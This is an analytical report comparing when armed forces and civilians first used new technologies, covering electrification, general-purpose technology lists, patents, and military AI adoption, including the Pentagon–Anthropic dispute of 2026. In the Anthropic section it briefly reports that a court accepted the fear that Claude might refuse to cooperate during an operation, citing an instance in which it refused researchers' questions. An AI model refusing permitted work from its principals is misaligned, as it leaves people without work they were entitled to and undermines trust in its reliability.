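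Ding and Dafoe also use submarines as evidence that narrower technologies spread faster. The US Navy acquired the *Holland*, usually considered the first modern submarine, in 1900, and thirteen years later every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet. The Royal Navy equipped its fleet with radio in 1900 and took fourteen years to reach what Ding and Dafoe count as widespread adoption. Radio looks much slower only because they measure from Hertz's experiments for radio and from a finished vessel for the submarine. Electrification was slow mainly because many separate uses had to spread, each on its own schedule, though any single use could spread about as fast as a new weapon.

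### Whether these technologies narrow military gaps

Other political scientists expect general-purpose technologies to help weaker armed forces catch up. A government can keep a stealth aircraft secret and refuse to export it, but companies want to sell commercial products to as many customers as possible. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argued that if military algorithms closely resemble civilian ones, they will probably spread quickly to armed forces around the world. Being first would then bring only a brief advantage, and gaps such as the one between the United States and China could narrow.

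Drezner (2019) argues in *Technological change and international relations* that a technology's effects on world politics depend on what kind of technology it is and how far governments drive its development. He contrasts general-purpose technologies with "prestige" technologies such as space exploration, which governments dominate and which have high initial costs. Private companies develop general-purpose technologies at lower initial cost, so he expects them to have a greater levelling effect.

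Ding and Dafoe answer that adopting a technology takes more than buying it. An army that buys a dynamo still needs engineers, suppliers and repair shops to electrify, and a country with a weak civilian industry can't import all of these quickly. Even advanced economies differ for decades in how widely they use a technology. Between 2000 and 2005, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan, long after personal computers had gone on sale in both countries. On this view, a general-purpose technology preserves or widens the military gap between countries when those with the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian industries.

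That conclusion is conditional. A challenger with a strong civilian industry could gain on the leader, as both Ding and Dafoe's theory and Horowitz's argument would predict. The Russian case can't test this prediction because Russia was behind Britain in both industry and electrification. Germany would be a better test, since it was challenging Britain at sea and its factories adopted electric power at about the same rate as American ones. Ding and Dafoe don't compare the German and British militaries.

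Horowitz's levelling argument is also conditional. He wrote that early adopters would keep a larger advantage if the most important military applications came from secret defence research, or if computing became so expensive that only the richest countries could afford it. Ding and Dafoe disagree with him mainly about how much a weaker army can do with a technology that anyone can buy. Russia's experience with electricity supports Ding and Dafoe, but searchlights spread quickly from France to other armies and navies. Gaps between armed forces probably narrow first where equipment works as soon as it is bought, and persist where its use requires a whole industry.

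### Cost and organisational change

Horowitz had already developed a broader theory, adoption capacity theory, of why some military innovations spread faster than others. Its two main variables are what an innovation costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. The first includes the price of each unit and whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military. Horowitz calls these variables financial intensity and organisational capital, according to *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, a bachelor's thesis (Bayer, 2023).

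An expensive innovation spreads slowly because few countries can pay for it. The need for organisational change can stop even a rich country from adopting one. A service may resist an innovation that would change what it regards as its main job, or lower the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so it initially saw carriers as a way to provide spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz thinks leading armed forces are especially prone to this mistake, because it's hard to argue for upheaval in an organisation that believes it is already winning.

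Ding and Dafoe accept that cost and organisation matter for any one innovation, and add that civilian industry affects all the innovations based on a general-purpose technology at once. But their American example fits Horowitz's theory better. The United States had plenty of electrical companies and engineers, but its Navy still took fifteen years to integrate radio because officers didn't want it. So a strong civilian industry may be necessary for rapid adoption, but it isn't sufficient.

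Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, whose work Bayer uses as an alternative to Horowitz's, emphasise that a country must also be able to design and manufacture the technology and have the infrastructure to support it. Spending money doesn't guarantee either. Russia's dependence on imported transformers fits this account, so the explanations overlap more than their names imply.

### One case, and wars that change the speed

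Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they rely mainly on a single case, electricity, which they chose because it is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. It therefore illustrates their argument well but is a weak test of it. They also recognise that an army differs from an economy. Companies that fail to adopt a useful machine lose customers to competitors, whereas an army can go for decades without fighting anyone. Armies also have no sales figures, so Ding and Dafoe can't measure how much electricity improved military effectiveness and have to infer it from dates of adoption and accounts of battles.

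These differences could make armies slower than companies in peacetime, but war can make them much faster. The First World War, together with acts of Congress and presidential orders, finally forced the US Navy to accept radio. Radar went from Watson-Watt's proposal in the 1930s to a pivotal role in the Second World War within about a decade. The main American agency for wartime research spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and ways to defeat it, more than on anything else. Governments could also overcome the shortage of skilled people. In 1942 Britain created an army corps to maintain and repair electrical equipment, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 officers and men.

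The threat of war may be enough to speed up adoption. *Technological change and the international system* found that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few countries and competition was therefore stronger. The finding concerns whole countries, so it doesn't show how quickly their armed forces changed. But it suggests that the intervals in the electricity case depended partly on how threatened governments felt, and that a government can shorten such intervals if it is frightened enough to pay for the training and overrule its admirals.

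## Counting cases: which technologies were used in war first

Armed forces can speed up a technology's development by funding it early, and they can also take decades to adopt one widely. Neither fact shows how often they are the first to use a new technology. People who claim that new technology reaches the military first usually cite examples, and there are many to choose from.

### Lists of war inventions

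*20 wartime inventions that quietly became part of everyday life* (Cabili, 2026) is a typical list. It includes radar, GPS and duct tape, but also penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928, and the ballpoint pen, which a Hungarian journalist patented in 1938. Governments paid to mass-produce penicillin during the Second World War, and the Royal Air Force bought ballpoints because fountain pens leaked at high altitude, but both products began as civilian work. A list that counts every product war affected at any stage would include almost any successful product.

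Stricter rules for what goes on the list wouldn't help much. Suppose armed forces had been the first users of only 20 of the 200 most important technologies since 1700. A writer could still list twenty true examples. Someone on the other side could list technologies that armies borrowed, such as barbed wire, which American farmers used to fence in cattle long before soldiers strung it in front of trenches. Without a count of all the technologies that could have been listed, neither writer can say how common their examples are.

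In *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, the blogger dynomight tells the stories of six inventors whose work ended up in war. Richard Gatling hoped his gun would make large armies unnecessary. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian pioneer of flight, later asked the League of Nations to ban the use of aeroplanes as weapons. One reader rightly objected that dynomight had clearly chosen the six cases to fit the theme, so they could start a larger analysis but couldn't show whether most technologies end up in war. The essay is also about where inventions ended up, not where people first used them. Alfred Nobel is one of the six, and miners had his dynamite before soldiers did.

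### General-purpose technologies since 1700

A fairer test starts from a list that was not compiled to show who used each technology first. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar published such a list in 2005. Their book, *Economic Transformations*, is about long-run growth and why it began in the West, according to a review by Mokyr (2006). They named 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, and 14 of these date from after 1700.

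The economists didn't record first uses, so the dates, verdicts and tally here are this report's own, and others could reasonably decide some cases differently. This report counts only operational use. Around 1770 the French army engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam wagon to pull cannon, but it never got beyond trials, so it doesn't make the automobile a military first. Naval dockyards count as military, and civilian government agencies count as civilian.

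CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* dates Thomas Newcomen's steam engine to 1712. The demand for it came from the owners of flooded coal mines, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Steam Engine in the British Industrial Revolution*. The Royal Navy was using steam by 1798, when its Inspector General replaced some of the horse-driven pumps at Portsmouth dockyard, according to Morriss's *Mechanical engineering*. That is a gap of 86 years, though an earlier military engine in another country would shorten it.

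Steamships also went from commercial to military use, but more quickly. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* became the first commercially successful steamer in 1807. In January 1815, General Andrew Jackson used a Mississippi river steamer to carry troops and supplies before the Battle of New Orleans. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, calls this the first use of a steamship in a military campaign.

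A dash in the table's last column means that the dates are the ones general histories usually give, which are less certain than the others.

| Technology | First civilian use | First military use | Who was first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712, pumping out mines | by 1798, dockyard pumps | Civilians | CORE Econ; Morriss |
| Factory system | 1771, Cromford cotton mill | state arsenals, earlier on a loose definition | Disputed | — |
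| Railway | 1825, Stockton and Darlington | 1830, moving a British regiment | Civilians | — |
| Iron steamship | 1807 (wooden), 1822 (iron) | 1815 (wooden), 1841 (iron) | Civilians | Weapons and Warfare, for wooden ships |
| Internal combustion engine | 1860s, workshop engines | by 1900, a US Navy submarine | Civilians | Ding and Dafoe, for the submarine's date |
| Electricity from generators | 1844, electroplating | by 1870–71, French searchlights | Civilians | Ding and Dafoe, for the searchlights |
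| Automobile | 1888, Benz's first sales | about 1900 | Civilians | — |
| Aeroplane | 1908–14, depending on the use | 1909–11, depending on the use | Disputed | — |
| Mass production | 1913, Ford's moving assembly line | early 1800s, on a loose definition | Disputed | — |
| Computer | 1951 | 1944 | Armed forces | — |
| Lean production | 1950s, Toyota | 1990s or later | Civilians | — |
| Internet | from 1969, university researchers | by 1972, military bases | Disputed | Cabili, for 1969 |
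| Biotechnology | 1982, engineered insulin | no confirmed operational use | Civilians | — |
| Nanotechnology | no single first use | no single first use | No verdict | — |

Civilians were clearly first in eight of the 14 cases and armed forces in one. Counting all four disputed cases as military-first would raise the armed forces' total to five, which is still fewer than eight and far from the clear majority that the military-first claim needs.

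Some militaries, however, were quick to adopt technologies that civilians had used first. Railways carried troops within about five years of the first public steam line. According to Blue (1973), a group of trading firms in India paid for a steamer, the *Diana*, after the colonial government declined to take part. She made no profit in her first year, but she worked. The government then bought her for the Burma War of 1824–26 and found her so useful that it kept her on the Irrawaddy river throughout the war.

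### The disputed entries

The aeroplane is the hardest case to classify. The US Army bought one from the Wright brothers in 1909 and trained officers to fly it. By then pilots were flying for prizes and paying crowds. In November 1910 a Wright aeroplane carried a shipment of silk to an Ohio department store, partly as a publicity stunt. Italian airmen flew reconnaissance missions in Libya in October 1911, and the first scheduled passenger airline began in 1914. Civilian use therefore came first if exhibitions or the silk delivery count as practical uses, but military use came first if only a regular transport service counts. As dynomight points out, Santos-Dumont suggested in 1904 that war would be the main practical use of airships.

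The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Cabili repeats the common story that the network's purpose was to survive a nuclear attack, but Charles Herzfeld, who approved the project at the Pentagon's research agency, later denied this and said the aim was to let researchers share scarce computers. The first four sites were three universities and a research institute, so civilian researchers were the first operational users. But many of them worked on defence contracts, and a defender of the military-first claim could fairly object to calling that civilian use.

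Whether mass production was first civilian or military depends on how it is defined. Ford was first, in 1913, if it means a moving assembly line, but navies and armies have an earlier claim if it means using special-purpose machines to make large numbers of identical parts. Morriss's *Machine tools mass production* describes the woodworking machines that Samuel Bentham, the navy's Inspector General, installed at Portsmouth, where the engineer Marc Brunel approached him in 1802. Brunel's machines later made thousands of pulley blocks for warships. American armouries then spent decades learning to make muskets with interchangeable parts.

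The factory system has the same problem. Its history is usually started with Richard Arkwright's water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, but the Venetian Arsenal employed thousands of shipbuilders on one site centuries earlier. Mokyr doubts that factory production is specific enough to belong on the list.

Electricity could have been a fifth disputed entry. The verdict in the table covers only current from generators, which is what economists usually mean by electricity. If batteries count, the order is much harder to establish, because the early uses include both the first civilian telegraphs and Russian experiments in setting off mines by wire.

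### What the list favours

A list made to explain economic growth avoids one bias but has another. It tends to make armed forces look late, because the technologies on it are likely to have had civilian customers early. Stealth aircraft could never appear on it, however important they became, because they have too few economic uses. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, also require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitute.

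A technology is also added to the list long after its first use. Bekar and colleagues note that the electronic computer clearly wasn't a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990. A government trying to predict whether its rival's army will get a new device before civilians do therefore can't tell in time whether the device will belong on the list.

It is also unclear which technologies belong on the list. Mokyr asks why ships qualify when screws don't, although almost every machine needs screws. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, complains that economists keep discovering more general-purpose technologies, and he quotes two economic historians who suspect that some entries are parts of others. The car and the aeroplane, for example, both depended on the internal combustion engine. Counting them as part of the engine, and mass production and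 lean production as part of the factory system, would hardly change the proportions. It would leave ten entries, with six civilian firsts, one military first, two disputed cases and nanotechnology still undecided.

The share of military firsts changes much more when the list comes from a different author. Vernon Ruttan chose six industries to show the influence of military orders, and two of them, computers and nuclear power, are clear military firsts. That is a third of his list, compared with a fourteenth of the economists' list.

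### Narrower technologies

Armed forces do better on this count with narrower technologies. The table below consists of cases that come up often in arguments about war and invention, plus three discussed earlier (submarines, fission and integrated circuits). Because this isn't a fair sample, the table can show how the result varies but not how often armed forces come first.

| Technology | First civilian use | First military use | Who was first | Source |
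|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1780s, bleaching cloth | 1915, poison gas | Civilians | — |
| Electric telegraph | 1839, a British railway | 1854, Crimean War | Civilians | — |
| Submarine | 1869, pearl diving off Panama | 1864, American Civil War | Armed forces | — |
| Dynamite | 1867, mining and construction | 1870–71, Franco-Prussian War | Civilians | dynomight |
| Radar | mid-1940s, merchant ships | 1937, British air defence | Armed forces | Cabili, for 1937 |
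| Liquid-fuel rocket | 1946, research at high altitude | 1944, V-2 missile | Armed forces | dynomight, for the V-2 |
| Nuclear fission | 1946, medical isotopes | 1945, atomic bombs | Armed forces | — |
| Laser | 1961, eye surgery | later in the 1960s, range-finding | Civilians | — |
| Integrated circuit | 1963, a NASA satellite | mid-1960s, Minuteman II | Civilians | — |
| Satellite navigation | 1967, merchant ships | 1964, US Navy | Armed forces | — |
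| Small drone | about 2010, hobby quadcopters | 1991, hand-launched aircraft | Disputed | — |

Five of the technologies were used first by the military, five were used first by civilians, and one is disputed. Except for the submarine, every military first falls between 1937 and 1964, when governments were fighting or preparing for very large wars. The military-first claim will therefore look strong if a list draws heavily on those years, and weak if it starts with the chemistry and railways of the industrial revolution.

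Some classifications also depend on how the technology is defined. In 1794 the French government began sending military news from Lille to Paris along a chain of towers with movable arms, which their inventor, Claude Chappe, called a telegraph. If that system counts, military use of the telegraph came first by decades. For small drones, the answer depends on the type. American troops flew hand-launched reconnaissance drones in the 1991 Gulf War, but the cheap quadcopters now common on battlefields began as toys and camera platforms.

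Rockets show why the difference between a trial and a real job matters. In 1930 a German club of space enthusiasts began launching liquid-fuel rockets from an abandoned ammunition dump outside Berlin, paid for with membership dues and a few donations. According to dynomight, the club ran short of money and approached the army in 1932, but turned down the contract it offered. The army hired away several of the club's most talented members, including 19-year-old Wernher von Braun, and the Gestapo shut the club down in 1934. Civilians flew these rockets more than ten years before the V-2 hit London, but they never had the money to make one do anything useful. This is an example of the early-buyer process, and it favours the military-first claim.

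Radar counts as a military first, though not a clear one. The French liner *Normandie* carried a radio device for detecting obstacles in 1935, two years before Britain's air defence network was operating, but the device seems to have been closer to an experiment than a dependable instrument.

The military clearly used satellite navigation first. Before GPS, the US Navy built Transit to help its missile submarines fix their position, and later opened it to civilians. Popular accounts often confuse the two systems. Cabili traces GPS to submarines that needed to find their position under the polar ice, but GPS signals don't penetrate sea water or thick ice to any useful depth, and the story better fits Transit.

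### Secret uses

Any such count relies on published dates, and armed forces have more reason than companies to hide what they are doing. A count made in 1990 would have listed public-key encryption as an American civilian invention, because GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, was still keeping its earlier work secret. According to the published record, GCHQ invented the method first, but nobody has shown that the agency used it operationally before civilians did. Computers were too slow to make the method very practical when GCHQ invented it, and the inventors' colleagues seem to have treated it largely as a curiosity.

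Secret military programmes can't explain away enough civilian firsts to make the military-first claim true of most technologies on the economists' list. A majority would be eight of the 14 entries. Adding nanotechnology and all four disputed cases to the computer would give the armed forces six, so they would still need two of the entries that now look civilian. A secret military biotechnology programme could supply one, since the Soviet Union did run a huge biological weapons programme in secret. But nobody could have hidden a railway in the 1820s, and an army that drove cars before 1888 would have left some trace.

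The risk is greater for recent technologies. Software leaves little physical evidence, and an intelligence agency can use a new code-breaking method for years without outsiders noticing. Counts that run to the present are therefore biased towards civilian firsts in their most recent entries. Governments usually declassify old projects eventually, which limits the bias. Britain declassified Colossus in the 1970s, which moved the computer's first operational use back to 1944. That use was still a military first, as it would have been without Colossus, because the next candidate was the US Army's ENIAC.

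### Weapons that states gave up

Armed forces don't always use whatever works, contrary to another assumption behind the military-first claim. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which had already developed and tested such weapons, and a 1972 treaty banned them for every country that joined. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, although a Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale and the US Army had been developing one.

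Nobel wrote to a friend that "War will instantly stop if the weapon is bacteriology", but governments gave up biological weapons and kept fighting wars.

These cases are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem. Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, so the ban on biological weapons came after their first use. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then broke it on an enormous scale. Biological weapons and blinding lasers were also fairly easy to give up. Germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them, and the laser ban still permits range-finders and devices that dazzle people temporarily. Santos-Dumont tried and failed to have aeroplanes banned as weapons, which would have been a much greater loss to armies.

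The ban on blinding lasers is the better counterexample, because it came before any army had adopted them as a standard weapon. It shows that a technology can be ready for war and still not reach the battlefield if governments find it repugnant enough and can do without it. Such cases rarely appear on lists of war inventions, because there is no first use in battle to date them by.

### What patents can measure

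Patents offer a much larger sample than any list of famous inventions. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) used them to test the common belief that military technologies spread less readily than civilian ones. Researchers had good reasons for that belief, including secrecy, export controls and demanding specifications that make products too expensive for civilian buyers, but they had mostly relied on case studies.

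Schmid collected about 17,700 inventions patented between 2006 and 2010 by the 35 organisations with the most military patents, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. Specialists at a patent database had classified 2,112 of these inventions as military, among them a system for refuelling one drone from another. Their manual classification left out some civilian inventions that the standard international category for weapons would have included, such as an electronic dart game from Sega.

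He measured diffusion by counting the later patents that cited each invention. The inventions averaged 2.3 citations, and 43 percent had none. He then compared military with civilian inventions, adjusting for the year, the range of technical fields each invention covered, the number of earlier patents it cited, and the number of jurisdictions where its owner had filed it.

Military inventions received about 3 percent fewer citations in Schmid's full sample, and about 10 percent fewer when the American patents were excluded. Both differences could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove the rates are equal. The figures are compatible with anything from about 11 percent fewer citations to 6 percent more in the full sample, and with as much as 21 percent fewer outside the United States. A large military disadvantage is unlikely, but a moderate one outside the United States remains possible.

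Schmid suggests that the barriers may be real but that military funding tends to produce general-purpose technologies, which spread widely enough to compensate. He took this idea from Ruttan and didn't test it. He also warns that his results can't be used to judge value for money, because a military patent may cost more to produce than a civilian one.

The study can't show who used a technology first, because a citation shows only that an inventor or examiner considered an earlier patent relevant. An invention can receive dozens of citations without anyone building it, and an army can use a device for years before another patent cites it. Citations to military inventions also include some from other military patents and from the same company, so they don't measure only the flow of ideas to civilians. The civilian comparison group consists of patents from organisations that do a lot of military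 work, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out most companies that develop civilian technology. Inventions that governments keep secret don't appear in the data.

Patent records alone aren't enough to test the military-first claim, because they don't show which product first contained each invention, who bought that product, or when the buyer put it to use.

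## Whether armed forces or civilians used AI first

The economists' list of general-purpose technologies does not include AI, so the count is not evidence of whether AI follows the usual pattern. The term "AI" also covers several technologies. A program that schedules cargo flights has little in common with one that writes essays, and each kind of system reached its first users at a different time.

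### Who paid and who invented

Armed forces were among the early funders of AI research. The US Office of Naval Research funded the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed to reporters in 1958. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, as the best-known AI systems do today. After about fifty tries, the perceptron could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. In the early 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, began supporting the main American AI laboratories. But a civilian charity, the Rockefeller Foundation, had already helped pay for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field.

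University researchers made most of the early AI inventions, often with military money. Companies later took over both the research and the funding. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and private investors have paid for nearly all the large models that use it. Research budgets therefore support the military-first claim for the 1960s but offer very little support for it in the 2020s.

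### Planning and image recognition

The order of first operational use is different again. The dates below from before 2024 are the ones general histories usually give.

| Kind of system | First civilian use | First military use | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems and automated planning | 1980, configuring computers | by 1991, Gulf War transport | Civilians |
| Image recognition that learns from examples | mid-1990s, reading bank cheques | 2017, drone video | Civilians |
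| Large language models | by 2022, writing and programming | 2024, military operations | Civilians |
| Models that find software flaws | 2024, a flaw in a common database | by April 2026, the NSA | Civilians, unless secret use came earlier |
| Weapons that select targets | none | by 1980, ship defence | Armed forces |

Expert systems are programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in so many combinations that customers often received the wrong parts. In 1980 it began checking orders with XCON, an expert system by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, and it later estimated that the system saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. The company paid for XCON, but DARPA had funded the research behind the programming language XCON was written in.

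By 1991 the US military was using DART, a planning program funded by DARPA, to schedule the movement of people and cargo for the Gulf War. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid its thirty years of spending on AI. The agency was judging its own spending, and its claim doesn't show that DART came first. The eleven-year gap may be an overestimate, since smaller military systems could have been working before DART.

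Banks began using neural network software from Bell Labs to read handwritten cheques in the mid-1990s. Image recognition improved sharply in 2012, and technology companies were soon using it to sort photographs. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and by December units in the Middle East were using its software to pick out vehicles and people. Google supplied some of the technology but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested.

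An earlier military candidate is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which by 1991 could find its way to a target by comparing pictures of the ground with stored images. But it didn't learn from examples. If matching stored patterns counts as AI, civilians were using it even earlier, since *Reader's Digest* had a machine reading typed text in the mid-1950s.

### Language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Businesses were using such models to draft advertisements by 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments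 from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it has supported the armed forces since June 2024. That was about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, a shorter gap than for railways.

Ordinary military staff waited longer for official access. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was still the only commercial model on classified systems in February 2026, while ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified ones.

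Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has complained that the department deployed too little AI in the past, as Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The dates support his claim, although he wants faster adoption and so has a reason to describe the past as slow.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, tried to end the delay with a six-page strategy memorandum, issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", which means reorganising work around AI, as factories had to do for electric motors, rather than just adding AI to existing work. Staff are to ask how they would have designed each procedure, tactic and plan if today's AI had existed at the time, and then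 redesign it.

Hegseth chose seven projects to set the pace. One is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Another is to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". A third is GenAI.mil, which is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification.

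The memorandum counts its deadlines in days, which give these dates:

| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 | Each service, command and agency names at least three further AI projects and hands over a catalogue of its data |
| 10 March | Each component submits a plan for hiring AI specialists |
| 9 April | The Pentagon's AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
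| 8 July | AI contracts start to include permission for "any lawful use" |
| 9 July | Users demonstrate first versions of the seven projects |
| Within 30 days of each public release | The newest commercial models reach the armed forces |

None of the deadlines requires a given share of the force to be using AI by a certain date. The goal in the last row also fits poorly with the claim that the military gets new technology first, because the time limit starts when the public gets the model. Even if the Pentagon always met that goal, soldiers would usually receive each new model after civilians did.

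Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk. It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also subjects exercises that make no meaningful use of AI to a funding review.

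### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" brought it into conflict with Anthropic, whose model, Claude, it used most on classified work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive explained why the company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026). He considered today's models too unreliable for such weapons. He did not object to the military's other uses of Claude, which included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

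The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Less than 24 hours later US forces reportedly used Claude in their opening attacks on Iran. Claude was part of the 2017 project's successor, the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and generates options for strikes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Anthropic tries to repair Pentagon ties after AI used in Iran war*.

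Anthropic's AI was hard to replace. An official conceded to Axios in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that for specialised government work "the other model companies are just behind". Air Force Times reported that Palantir, which runs Maven, had built parts of it with Anthropic's programming tool and would have to rebuild them. It also found staff "slow-rolling" the change. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to a replacement, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

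Anthropic sued over two designations Hegseth had made under different laws, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in California struck one down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and get people killed. The evidence included an instance in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later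 fixed the problems the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the model after delivery.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

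The Pentagon had given itself until 30 September to end all work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 20 November a television interviewer asked Michael whether it still used Claude. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so it may still have used Claude for other activities. The Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia by May. If Michael was right, it replaced a model in the middle of a war in under nine months, which suggests that it depends on commercial models in general more than on any one of them.

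The new suppliers also set conditions. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI published these limits on 8 July, the day by which Hegseth had wanted "any lawful use" in AI contracts. They closely resemble the limits that got Anthropic blacklisted, and it's unclear how the Pentagon reconciles them with its own rule.

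The American government has much less leverage over Anthropic than it had over the first chipmakers. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, more than the $200 million its Pentagon contract could have been worth. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, while it was still blacklisted.

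### Models that find software flaws

Part of the Pentagon was using Anthropic's most powerful model for cyber operations while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. The model, Mythos Preview, is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers, was already using it in April 2026, according to an Axios report cited in TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban*. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which summarises that report, says it is not publicly known whether the agency has used Mythos in live attacks.

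The NSA's access also depended on politics. Parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Companies appear to have used AI for this work first. Google said in 2024 that one of its AI systems had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database built into most phones. Anthropic gave Mythos to Amazon, Microsoft and other companies in April 2026, at about the time the NSA's use became public. Those companies and their partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A secret programme could have come earlier, as GCHQ's encryption did. But the NSA probably didn't have a better model of its own, since it would then have had little reason to take one from a blacklisted supplier.

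### Weapons that select targets

Civilians have no use for a weapon that picks its own targets, so armed forces were bound to be first. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains the categories:

- **Semi-autonomous:** the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.
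- **Human-supervised:** the weapon selects and attacks targets, while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Fully autonomous:** the weapon selects and attacks targets without a person in the loop.

American policy allows all three. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can meet that requirement by studying the situation and deciding to release the weapon. The policy is a defence department directive, not a law, so a defence secretary can change it but must tell Congress within 30 days.

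Such weapons are much older than today's AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without an order, while the crew supervises. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Newer claims are harder to check, because a drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target. Most of what is known about the four countries below dates from 2025 or earlier:

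| Country | In service | Prototypes, trials and displays | Claims without independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Phalanx; missiles that find an assigned ship by themselves | Uncrewed jets to accompany fighters, first flown in 2025 | Plans for thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025, a goal it reportedly missed |
| China | Harpy drones bought from Israel in the 1990s | Uncrewed aircraft, submarines and armed ground robots in a 2025 parade | State media accounts of swarms that divide targets among themselves |
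| Russia | Lancet attack drones, whose operators choose the targets | Marker, a ground robot | Ukrainian intelligence's statement that the V2U drone finds and chooses its own targets |
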